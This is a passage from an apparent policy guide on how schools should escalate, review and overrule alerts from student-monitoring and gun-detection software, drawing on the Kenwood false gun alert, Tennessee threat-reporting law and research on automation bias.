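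Vendors escalate alerts differently, so a school that changes vendors can't assume that its old routine will still work. Lightspeed Systems' *Lightspeed Alert* counts a goodbye letter among the signs of an imminent threat. GoGuardian's *Alert Phases* (updated in July 2026) sorts alerts by what the student seems to be doing. A student who writes "I want to die" falls under suicide ideation, which triggers an email but no call from GoGuardian's review team. Smoothwall might well call about the same words if its reviewer suspected a risk to life.

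GoGuardian also lets schools set a separate sensitivity for each category, such as suicide or violence. That fits the formula, because errors do more harm in some categories than in others. A similar argument supports separate settings for students already known to be at risk. Real concerns are more common in that group, so the same score implies a higher probability of a real concern, and a lower cutoff is reasonable. Those students will probably also get more false positives, so staff should be careful about treating a long list of alerts as a sign of guilt.

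Linewize's *Considerations and Best Practices* recommends raising the alert level that triggers an email if staff get too many emails. Linewize, Smoothwall's sister brand, keeps alerts below that level in its portal for 15 months and suggests that staff review them periodically. Someone has to be assigned this review, or the alerts will sit unread in the portal instead of in staff inboxes.

### A one-page escalation table

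The table below is a draft for an American district. A school can match each vendor's levels to its rows.

| Level | Evidence required | Person told | Time limit | Who may go further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | A keyword or low score, with nothing worrying in the surrounding text | Nobody; it stays on the dashboard | Staff read a sample each month | Safeguarding lead |
| 2. Look | A possible concern, with no sign of a plan or immediate danger | Safeguarding lead or deputy | End of the school day, or of the next one if it arrives later | Safeguarding lead |
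| 3. Talk | A wish to die or to hurt someone, without a plan; or other distress that an adult has read in context | Counselor, or the person on call; a parent, if safe | Same day, weekends included | Lead and counselor together |
| 4. Assess | A stated intention to kill or injure, plus a method, target, time or access to a weapon | Assessment team and principal; a parent, if safe | Phone call within 15 minutes, at any hour | Principal, after speaking to a team member |
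| 5. Emergency | Signs that a life is in danger now, such as an overdose or a student on the way to school with a gun | Emergency services, then the principal | Immediately | Anyone, without approval |

Nobody can tell a 20 percent risk from a 15 percent one by reading a message. The evidence column therefore lists facts a person can check, and a high score alone never moves an alert past level 2. Level 5 needs no approval, because a teacher who finds a student unconscious shouldn't have to look for the principal. The full document should also name who can cancel an escalation.

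BPS101's *Lightspeed Alert Response Procedure*, which the Illinois district has posted as a proposed policy, has several of these features. Principals must review a "high" alert by the end of the school day. The technology department maintains the system but does not judge alerts. Staff bring in police "only when needed". The rule for evenings is less convincing, because a principal can leave a "high" alert that arrives after school until the next school day, so one from Friday evening could wait until Monday. Bethel Public Schools' *Lightspeed Alert* describes the same rule in a Connecticut district. The delay is reasonable for a crude joke, but a "high" alert could also be about a student who wants to die and hasn't mentioned a plan, which is why level 3 above includes weekends.

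### Nights and holidays

Linewize reports that some districts typically see more level 3 to 5 alerts outside school hours than during them. It tells schools to have someone available around the clock, and suggests splitting the hours or setting up an on-call schedule. GoGuardian's *Escalation Lists* calls for at least two scheduled staff at all times, plus a "Last Responder" who can answer and act at any hour.

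The person on call at 2 a.m. also needs a way to find the student. Linewize's reviewers give only a username, so that person must have access from home to the student's address and the parents' phone numbers.

If nobody at the school answers, the vendor may decide what happens next. When a threat is imminent, Lightspeed's reviewers call each school contact in turn, then the police if they reach no one. Gaggle says about 0.41 percent of the incidents it reports lead to police welfare checks. If it reported about 360,000 incidents in 2020–21, as estimated earlier, that would be nearly 1,500 visits. Some may have saved lives. But a school that doesn't keep its phone list up to date unintentionally lowers its threshold for sending police.

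Linewize lets schools use the local police as backup contacts under a written agreement. This costs little, but it puts an officer in the role that the escalation table assigns to a counselor. Neighboring districts could share a night rota instead, since level 4 and 5 alerts should be rare in any one district.

Before a holiday, a school should find out what its monitoring system's pause button does. Pausing Smoothwall stops it from raising alerts, while pausing GoGuardian stops only the notifications. GoGuardian keeps detecting, so staff could come back in January to two weeks of unread warnings. If the school can't have staff on duty over the holidays, it should tell families the dates when nobody will be watching.

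### When to tell parents

Parents should usually hear about a level 3 or 4 alert the same day. They may know what the message meant, and at night they are the only people who can sit with the student or lock away any pills. The school has to call the parents itself. GoGuardian's team, for example, contacts only the people on the school's list.

Calling home could sometimes put the student in danger. If a message suggests that someone at home is hurting the student, staff should contact child protective services first and let them advise on when to speak to the family. When there is time, a counselor should also ask the student what would happen if a parent found out.

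A self-harm alert can also reveal to a student's family that the student is LGBTQ, as happened in Durham. Staff can often avoid this by telling parents about the danger without sharing the message. "She has written about hurting herself, and we'd like someone to stay with her tonight" gives a parent enough information to act without revealing that she wrote it after a breakup with another girl. If staff decide not to call the parents, they should record the reason, get a second person to agree and find another safe adult. Where the law gives parents a right to the information, a lawyer should settle the wording before the school needs it.

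### Polk County and involuntary examinations

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years were followed by 72 involuntary hospitalizations under the state's Baker Act, according to Lurye. The Act lets authorities require a mental health examination of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. About one alert in seven therefore ended in involuntary hospitalization, the most coercive response available short of arrest.

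That could be the right number. Lawrence, a far smaller district, received more than twice as many alerts in ten months, so Polk's safety officers were probably seeing only the more serious ones. Some of the 72 students may be alive because of an examination. The decisions can't be judged without knowing what each student had written, whether a counselor saw the student first, and what the examining clinician concluded, and none of this is public.

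Gaggle was probably not the main source of these examinations either. Bay News 9 (2019) reported that authorities held 258 Polk students under the Act in 2018–19, twice as many as the year before, in a district of more than 105,000. The Gaggle cases average 18 a year. The two figures may cover different periods, so the comparison is rough.

The examination itself can harm students, and schools should count that harm when they weigh false positives. Sam Boyd, an attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), told Lurye that a very high number of children remember it as traumatic. Five students with disabilities and their parents sued the Palm Beach County district over such examinations. According to SPLC's *D.P., et. al. v. School Board of Palm Beach County, et al*, the district started at least 1,216 examinations between the 2016 and 2020 school years, including 252 of elementary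 school students. The SPLC describes children leaving school handcuffed in the back of a police car and facilities holding them for up to 72 business hours. A school will set the threshold for this step much too low if it assumes that a false alarm leads only to an awkward talk with a counselor.

### Mandatory reporting and the Tennessee arrest

The mother of the Tennessee 13-year-old who joked about killing "all the Mexico's" told Lurye that officers interrogated and strip-searched her daughter and that the girl spent the night in a cell. Her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day, according to their lawsuit. A court then confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

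Under the escalation table above, her message would have gone to the safeguarding lead, who could have read the rest of the chat. Tennessee law left less room for that review. WomensLaw's *Threats of school-related mass violence; offenses and penalties* reproduces the statute as it stood in July 2025. Anyone who knew of a threat of mass violence at a school had to report it to the police immediately, and knowingly failing to do so was a misdemeanor. In terms of the formula, the legislature had set the police threshold close to zero. It had also changed the consequences for the principal, who risked prosecution for knowingly failing to report a threat but usually risked nothing for a needless report.

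The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 882*, a 2024 law, now requires a district to carry out a threat assessment before expelling a student for such a threat, and bars expulsion if the threat was not "valid". But the duty to report every threat immediately remained. ProPublica, which investigated the law with WPLN, described an autistic teenager with an intellectual disability who told a teacher that his backpack would blow up if anyone touched it. Police found a stuffed bunny inside and charged him anyway.

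State Senator Ferrell Haile argued in 2025 that police and prosecutors, not principals or counselors, should judge whether a threat is credible. A principal may lack the training to investigate, or may want to protect the school's reputation. By 2026 Haile had changed his position, after a fifth grader with a disability in his district faced a felony charge over an outburst. He told a committee that some counties charged every threat, even those already found not credible.

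Haile co-wrote the bill that narrowed the duty to report threats. Since July 1, 2026, people in Tennessee have had to report a threat only if it is credible. The Tennessee Department of Education's *2026 Legislative Report* (2026) describes a credible threat as one that would make someone reasonably expect an act of mass violence. The girl's message would probably not qualify if the principal read the whole conversation. A principal who saw only the flagged line might still report it, and ProPublica notes that the police don't have to consider credibility before making an arrest. Schools in other states should check which responses in their escalation table the law already requires, including those for suspected child abuse.

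Reporting too much can also be expensive. A Chattanooga charter school paid $100,000 to settle a lawsuit over an autistic 11-year-old it had reported to the police, according to ProPublica. It also agreed to train its staff to report only valid threats.

### Separating a statement from a threat

Behavioral threat assessment is a method for judging whether a student who has made a threat actually poses one. It starts from what the student is doing and is able to do, as well as the words. The State of Tennessee's *Managing Hoax Threats* suggests asking first about the person's motive, their knowledge of how to carry out the threat, and their access to the means. A threat is more credible when it is detailed or when there are signs of preparation, such as hit lists, maps, and documented times and places.

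According to published reports, the Tennessee girl named a day and a group of people while answering friends who had been teasing her. The reports mention no weapon, place or preparation. Reading the chat log for a few minutes and talking with her would have answered most of the questions. If she had also been searching for guns and drawing a plan of the cafeteria, the same message would have suggested a more serious threat.

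Monitoring software captures only part of this evidence, so a team should make the decision. The Colorado Attorney General's *Guide to Addressing Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a team that can include administrators, counselors and law enforcement officers, and can bring in family members or child protective services. The team combines reports and observations from several sources, judges how severe the concern is and plans how to help. The plan matters even when the threat is empty. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2024), describes student threats as often "akin to cries for help" and favors early support from mental health professionals.

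Confirming that a threat is real doesn't settle how to punish the student. Dewey Cornell, a psychologist who studies threat assessment, told ProPublica that expulsion could be unsafe even if schools expelled only students whose threats were valid, because he would not want to turn away a child he thought was dangerous.

### Low thresholds or high ones

People who favor low thresholds argue that risking an unnecessary ten-minute conversation is better than risking a student's death. Early signs of trouble are also faint, so a system that requires strong evidence will flag students when it is late to help them. Amy Bennett of Lightspeed told Lurye that monitoring helps understaffed schools "be proactive rather than punitive". Anne Costello, a school board member in Lawrence, said, "Sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good."

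In a letter to US senators, Gaggle (2021) quoted Melissa Craven, an emergency manager who had been woken at 2 a.m. on a Saturday and was "grateful that they have no hesitation in picking up the phone". Beverly Miller, of Greeneville City Schools in Tennessee, described a call near midnight about a girl with a detailed suicide plan. The district then arranged help for the girl. Such accounts from school staff can be persuasive, but the company chose these examples. Miller's case would have been flagged even with a high threshold, so it supports answering calls at night more than it supports flagging more messages.

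People who favor high thresholds doubt that a false alarm ends with a conversation. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Lurye that monitoring has "routinized law enforcement access and presence in students' lives". For families like the Tennessee girl's, the harm from the alert was the arrest. Monitoring also does harm that no single case shows if students learn to keep their worst thoughts off any device an adult might read.

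Much of this dispute is about how often looking into an alert leads to something worse, and the formula can include that. The earlier estimates put the harm of an unneeded look at 1, a miss at 99 and a mistaken police visit at about 25. If one false alert in ten ends with a police visit, the average harm of a false alert is about 3.5, and the threshold for raising an alert rises from 1 percent to 3.4 percent. If every false alert ended that way, the threshold would be about 21 percent. A school that wants a low threshold for counselors therefore has to keep the higher one for police, even when the principal is frightened and the message looks bad.

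## Giving staff the authority and the means to overrule an alert

On October 20, 2025, four teenagers were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a ride home from football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was holding a bag of chips. Omnilert's gun detection software raised an alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times.

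| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The people responsible for judging the alert correctly overruled it within two minutes, but police still arrived 17 minutes later. In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen said officers pointed guns at him, told him to kneel and handcuffed him.

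### What the inspector general found, and what the students allege

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints and gave the district its findings in November 2025. The Banner has the fullest account. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that a person zooming in like this on a phone could overlook the text that cancelled the alert. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after trying to contact the safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the grounds.

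Fifteen people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The district told investigators that it had trained principals and assistant principals in person before turning on the software. It supplied no attendance logs, so the investigators couldn't verify this.

The inspector general also found that the software "did not show any bias", because it analyzes moving objects and doesn't use a person's race or gender. It raised the alert because of the position and angle of Allen's hand and of the item sticking out of it. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes race played a part. He doubts the software works equally well on dark-skinned people, and he asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white.

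The finding doesn't fully answer either point. Software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about one group than another, for example if a dark hand and a dark object are harder to tell apart in poor light. To rule that out, someone would have to compare false alert rates across groups. Davis's question about the principal is about a human decision, so no test of the software could settle it. But nobody has shown that race affected the alert or the call.

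The four students sued on November 17, 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. The complaint alleges that Omnilert's own reviewers missed the error, that the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, and that the police unlawfully stopped and searched all four students. The complaint also says the responding officers had not seen the cancellation, according to Simpson (2026) in *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun*.

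No court has ruled on these allegations, and one is open to dispute. The complaint, as quoted by Griffith (2026) in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*, alleges that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". But the district did have a procedure, under which trained safety staff validate or cancel each alert and only validated alerts go to the police. The students would have a stronger case if they argued that this procedure was inadequate because it left a principal with a picture of an apparent gun and free to pass it on.

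### A cancellation has to reach everyone who can act

The district's update says that other administrators receive alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes". But anyone who is told of a gun can phone the police, and most people would. An override therefore has to reach everyone who can act on the alert, even if the procedure gives them no decision to make.

The more people receive an alert, the more likely it is that someone will miss its cancellation and pass it on. If each recipient has a 2 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 6 percent with three recipients and about 26 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁵) with 15. The inspector general sensibly recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, but a shorter list also makes it more likely that nobody answers. For a gun alert, it could also delay a lockdown, because a principal who hears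 two minutes late locks the doors two minutes late. One compromise is to tell the principal at once, with an instruction to secure the building, and to leave the decision to send police with the safety staff.

Cancelling an alert should change the alert itself, so that anyone who opens the old link sees "CANCELLED 7:06 p.m." across the picture. A separate cancellation message arrives below the first one, and a person studying the first may not scroll down. Having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, as the inspector general recommended, would help. A screenshot would still show whatever status the alert had when someone took it, but printing "Check status before acting" and a number to call on every image would cost almost nothing.

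Police need the same information. WMAR reports that the inspector general found the district loses control of alert notifications once law enforcement is involved. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends logging cancellations automatically in the dispatch system, having dispatchers check an alert's status before they send anyone, and telling officers when a call began with an AI alert. The committee represents one side of the lawsuit, but these are good suggestions whoever wins. Telling officers could matter most to the student, since an officer who knows that software flagged the "gun" has a reason to look carefully at what the student is holding.

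The group also wants designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That rule needs an exception for new evidence. A principal who sees a pistol through the window should call the police immediately, whatever the alert's status. If the principal has only the picture that safety staff already rejected, the call should go to the safety staff, who must be available to answer it.

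The same failure can happen less visibly with text monitoring, where a lead may cancel an alert after the system has emailed the student's parents and a counselor. A school can check for this by raising a test alert, cancelling it, and, ten minutes later, asking everyone who received it what they believe its status is.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, which leads people to believe false alarms. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many unhelpful alerts, and it leads people to ignore true ones. The same person can suffer from both. For example, a lead who has stopped reading "medium" alerts may still trust one marked "imminent" completely.

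According to the complaint, the software at Kenwood put the probability of a gun at 90 percent. No principal should have read that as nine chances in ten of a real gun, and anyone who did would have called the police. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts it then forwarded to the district over two years required notifying the police. Out of every 10,000 flagged objects, that leaves 400 alerts and fewer than four calls to the police. The complaint goes too far in calling more than 99 percent of the alerts false positives, because some of the alerts that didn't require police were for replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look.

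Automation bias can also occur when the software raises no alert. A teacher who is worried about a withdrawn student may defer to the software over their own judgment, assuming it would have flagged anything serious.

Alert fatigue is easier to measure. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, studied 112 primary care clinicians who received automatic reminders about their patients. Each additional reminder in a visit made them about 30 percent less likely to accept one. People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they are trying hard. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much like baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half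 of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

The Kenwood principal took the alert seriously and examined the picture, so she was not suffering from alert fatigue, at least in the usual sense. A district that responded by telling staff to pay more attention to alerts would have misunderstood the case.

### Whether professionals correct the machine

The best evidence that staff can overrule an alert comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, call screeners there have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on county records to score each referral from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. The screener, who has heard the caller's account, recommends whether to investigate. The default for the highest scores is to investigate, and a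 supervisor must approve any exception.

For a time, a software fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs and show screeners the wrong scores without anyone realizing it. This created a natural experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The tool had clearly changed how screeners decided, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

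Nobody had told the screeners which scores were wrong, so they presumably noticed when a number didn't fit what they had heard on the phone or could see in the records. The study doesn't show that each departure from a score was right, because the county can't know what would have happened to a child in a case it chose not to investigate. It also covers the mix of large and small errors that a fault happened to produce.

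Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analyzed four years of decisions at the same hotline. If the county had followed the tool in every case, the rate of investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With screeners deciding, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, the screeners said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they took to be the tool's limitations.

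County officials objected that the comparison was hypothetical because the tool had never made decisions alone. That is true, but comparing the screeners' decisions with the tool's alone is the only way to see what the screeners added. A stronger objection is that screeners could narrow the gap by investigating the wrong families, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that they made better decisions.

Experiments with planted errors are much less encouraging. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. The figures for inexperienced radiologists were 80 and 20 percent.

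Warning people about automation bias doesn't seem to prevent it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases and a language model's advice on them to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. This group's diagnostic accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the other group.

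Professionals also struggle to notice when a system is unfair. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) tested 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The participants in the experiment, run for the European Commission's research center, were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

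Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant whose accuracy the experimenters secretly controlled. In the first of three experiments, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than when working alone if the assistant was right, and 15 points lower if it was wrong. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not remove the effect. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

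### The case against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require a person to oversee an official algorithm. He argues that most of them call for oversight that, evidence suggests, people can't reliably provide. Worse, he thinks, the requirement can shield a bad system from criticism, because an agency can buy a faulty tool, assign an employee to oversee it, and blame the employee when the tool fails.

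Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The Allegheny results weaken Green's case for pessimism, since they show professionals correcting a faulty tool in ordinary work, but they support his demand for evidence just as much. Screeners there had information the tool lacked, experience with similar cases and a recognized way to disagree. A policy that requires only that a human make the final decision provides none of these.

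None of these studies involved school staff or alerts about students' messages. Like an Allegheny screener, a safeguarding lead may know something beyond the alert, such as that the student's grandfather has died or that the class is reading *Macbeth*. But the lead has much less time and sees far fewer real cases in proportion to false ones. A vendor reviewer, who has a stranger's message and a score, is closer to the radiologists, as was the Kenwood principal, who had an image and a claim about it. The experiments also planted errors in as many as half of the cases, unlike a dashboard where most alerts are false and staff know it. The percentages therefore don't transfer, but it is reasonable to expect that people who review school alerts will also correct a machine when they have independent information and tend to follow it when they don't.

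A school can test in an afternoon whether alert scores influence its staff's decisions. It would take 40 closed alerts, remove the names, and randomly assign high scores to 20 and low scores to the other 20. If staff would escalate 12 of the high-scored alerts and four of the low-scored ones, the scores are probably influencing them, because chance would rarely produce so large a gap.

### What an override needs

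Staff should read the student's words, with what came before and after, and record a first impression before they see the score. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs of this kind with 199 people, including one that made them decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. The designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than adding an explanation did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a school should expect complaints. The score can still decide which alert the lead opens first, because a suicidal message shouldn't wait behind a joke.

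One named person should be responsible for each alert at any moment, with a deputy who takes over at a stated time. If an alert goes to five people, each may assume that another has dealt with it.

Staff need paid time during the working day to decide whether to overrule an alert. A lead who opens alerts between lessons will tend to accept the system's suggestion because that takes less time than reading the alert.

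Staff should be able to upgrade alerts as well as cancel them. If they can only cancel, they can remove false positives but can't correct alerts that the system has rated too low. For example, the software might rate "I gave Sam my guitar, he'll look after it" as low risk. A counselor who knows that the student loves that guitar should be able to upgrade the alert so that someone talks to the student immediately. Upgrading should take no more clicks than cancelling.

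Staff should only have to give a short reason for overruling an alert. The outcome codes used to count false positives are enough for most alerts, with a line of free text for anything unusual. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions on an annotation task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. A form that requires three paragraphs to cancel an alert and nothing to escalate it would probably have the same effect. The log should still record who made each decision and when, because later reviews of overrides depend on it.

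In grave cases, two readers should have to agree before cancelling an alert. If each wrongly dismisses 10 percent of real threats and they judge independently, together they will wrongly dismiss 1 percent. But if each wrongly upholds 20 percent of harmless messages, the pair will uphold 36 percent, since either reader can block the cancellation. Those extra false alarms are worth accepting for a message about killing someone, but not for one about a blocked game. The second reader should see the message before hearing the first reader's opinion, or the two judgments won't be independent.

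Sending armed police is a grave step too, so it deserves review by a second person when there is no sign of immediate danger. If a school requires two people to cancel an alert but only one to call the police, its procedure favors escalation.

Schools should not penalize staff for a reasoned override, because the right to override an alert is of little use to people who think their manager is counting how often they use it. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami et al., 2022), based on observations of and interviews with workers at the Allegheny hotline, found that organizational pressures and incentives helped determine how far workers relied on the hotline's AI tool.

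### One alert on two screens

In an invented example, 14-year-old Maya writes in a group chat on her school account on a Wednesday afternoon, "After Friday you won't have to put up with me any more." The software scores the message 91 out of 100 for suicide risk.

| | Bad screen | Good screen |
|---|---|---|
| What appears first | A red banner: "91% SUICIDE RISK" | The flagged line, with 20 messages on either side |
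| The score | The largest thing on the page | Hidden until the lead records a first view, then "Last year 14 of our 60 alerts above 90 were real" |
| Choices | A large "Escalate" button; "Dismiss" in a menu | Cancel, downgrade, change category and upgrade, all the same size |
| Cost of disagreeing | A written justification and the principal's approval | One code and an optional note |
| If nobody decides | After ten minutes, an automatic email to her parents | After ten minutes, a phone call to the deputy |
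| After a decision | A second message to some recipients | A new status on every copy, and a list of who has opened it |

The badly designed screen shows the lead one frightening line and a number. To dismiss the alert, the lead must write an explanation that could look terrible later, so the lead escalates the alert. A counselor pulls Maya out of class while her father reads an email about suicide.

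On the good screen, the lead sees that Maya's friends are arguing about who will bring her leaving cake. Maya is moving to her father's house on Saturday and will change schools. The lead notes "probably not suicidal" before looking at the score. The score is 91, but the lead keeps that judgment because the line beneath the score shows that most alerts like this are false.

Eleven messages earlier, though, Maya wrote, "i don't feel safe at dads but whatever." The software gave that line a low score. The lead changes the category from suicide to a concern about home and arranges for the counselor to talk to Maya that day about both suicide and home. Nobody contacts her father until the counselor has spoken to her and the school has taken advice from child protective services. If the lead could only confirm or dismiss the suicide alert, they would have had to either raise a false alarm or miss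 what Maya disclosed about home.

The drawback of the good screen is that it shows the lead 40 messages by several children when the software flagged only one message, and most of those children did nothing to attract attention. A school could show five messages on either side of the flagged one and let the lead ask for more, but in this example that would have hidden the most important line.

### Fear of blame after a miss

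Staff have a rational reason to let alerts stand. If a lead cancels an alert and the student later attempts suicide, the log will name the lead as the person who cancelled it. If the lead escalates a joke, the student and family bear most of the harm, and the lead has an awkward phone call. The school may have decided that a miss is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary check, but it may feel more like a million times as bad to the lead, who decides whether to cancel the alert.

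The Kenwood lawsuit complicates this. According to Simpson, the students are suing the principal and a school safety officer as well as the institutions, and what the principal allegedly did wrong was to pass an alert on. Escalating isn't always the safe choice for staff, either. A district that wants careful decisions has to protect people who make them in both directions, and a written policy might say:

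> The school will judge a decision to cancel, downgrade or upgrade an alert by the information reasonably available at the time and the care taken, whatever happened afterwards. It will not discipline anyone for a reasoned decision that proves wrong. This protection does not cover a false record, a failure to make a legally required report, or a decision made without reading the alert.

The policy should also say who pays for a lawyer if a family sues. The school's insurer and the staff union should see the policy before an incident happens. If something goes wrong, a colleague who doesn't know the outcome should assess the alert before anyone judges the lead.

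A policy like this can't change negligence law, bind a court or a licensing body, or remove a duty to report suspected abuse. It also doesn't help a lead who has time to read only 60 of 90 alerts. In that situation the school has made a miss likely, and it owes the lead at least a promise not to punish them for it.

The policy's exceptions address most of the concern that it excuses carelessness. Having no such policy would be worse, because a lead who is afraid to cancel any alert will pass them all to the principal, who will develop alert fatigue and stop reading them.

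### Who should decide in England

Someone other than the person who runs the software should judge the alerts. In England, the Department for Education's *Filtering and monitoring* standard makes the designated safeguarding lead responsible for any safeguarding or child protection matter that monitoring identifies. IT staff, whether employees or contractors, maintain the systems, supply the reports and carry out actions after a concern. They record any safeguarding concern they come across and report it to the lead. Senior leaders buy the systems and make sure staff have training, and governors have overall strategic responsibility.

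In March 2026 the UK Safer Internet Centre consulted on changes to its filtering and monitoring definitions. Its *Summary of proposed changes for the 2026 Filtering and Monitoring definitions* says that technical staff may administer systems but "should not hold safeguarding decision-making responsibility", and describes a known risk that schools unintentionally give them this responsibility. That is the clearest statement of the division, but the final text of *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools*, published in May, omits it. The final text still places responsibility with school leaders, governors and the safeguarding lead.

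A school therefore shouldn't cite the March wording as a rule. It can instead cite the department's standard, which has nearly the same effect because it assigns the response to the safeguarding lead and gives IT staff a duty to report. Even a network manager with good instincts who closes alerts because they "look like nonsense" is making decisions that belong to the safeguarding lead.

This can be hard to arrange in a small school, where one person may do several jobs. The department accepts that its job titles won't fit every setting and asks schools to give each responsibility to the most relevant person. If the same teacher runs the software and deputizes for the safeguarding lead, that teacher needs safeguarding training and should log the two kinds of work separately. The software's permissions should match the policy. A technician may need permission to change settings, but rarely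 needs permission to close an alert about self-harm.

The final text also tells schools to understand how to report false positives and false negatives to the provider. The safeguarding lead should decide what to report, because the lead knows which alerts were wrong, and the technician can send it.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives the most detailed legal description of an override, although it applies to high-risk systems and most school safety monitoring falls outside that category. It requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stop it. Those people must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organization using the system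 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

To overrule an alert, a counselor needs the authority to cancel it without asking a principal. The counselor also needs enough support to review each alert, which someone with 200 alerts and no deputy does not have.

Article 14 is weaker on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It says overseers must be enabled to remain aware of this tendency. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training in AI and still followed bad advice, so awareness seems to offer little protection. Green's objection applies here too, because a school could appoint a competent person, provide a stop button and never find out whether anyone corrects a mistake. Schools outside the Act's scope can improve on its text by hiding the score from staff at first and testing them with false scores.

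For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 generally also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The requirement doesn't cover gun cameras, but a school could adopt the same rule for their alerts. Baltimore County came close, since three people reviewed the Kenwood images, but it had no rule that their decision was binding on everyone else.

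### What nobody in a school should be able to switch off

In England, the authority to override does not extend to illegal content. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove images of child sexual abuse from the internet, and a counter-terrorism police unit maintain lists of illegal websites for filters to block. *Filtering and monitoring* says that filters must be designed so that nobody in a school, academy trust or local authority, including system administrators, can disable, override or alter these lists. *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026) repeats the rule.

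The rule applies to the filter, which blocks pages, but not to monitoring alerts. If a student clicks a bad link by accident and the system reports an attempt to reach illegal material, the safeguarding lead can conclude that the student did nothing wrong and record that, but the page stays blocked. If the list wrongly blocks a harmless page, the school has to raise it with the filtering provider. This is slow, but a local exception for illegal material would be far more dangerous than a short delay.

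Schools should still be able to adjust everything else on the filter. A school that blocks a page about breast cancer or the Holocaust needs to be able to unblock it before the lesson ends. The filtering guidance calls for schools to have that control, with the same safeguards on changes as for monitoring.

In the United States, by contrast, the Children's Internet Protection Act, which applies to schools that receive certain federal discounts, lets an authorized person disable the filter while an adult is using the computer for genuine research or another lawful purpose. A district that wants an English-style lock on illegal material has to ask its vendor for one.

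No school account should be able to delete an entry from the override log before its retention period ends. If the person who cancelled an alert can also delete the record of cancelling it, a family has no way to find out what the school knew and when. Staff should be able to add a correction to an entry, with their name and the time.

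## Letting students and families challenge an alert

Staff can cancel a mistaken alert themselves, but a student or parent has to persuade someone else to do it. To do so, they need to know that the alert exists, what triggered it and whom to ask. Students in Lawrence, Kansas, knew almost none of this when Gaggle's software wrongly flagged their photographs as nudity and removed them.

### The missing photographs in Lawrence

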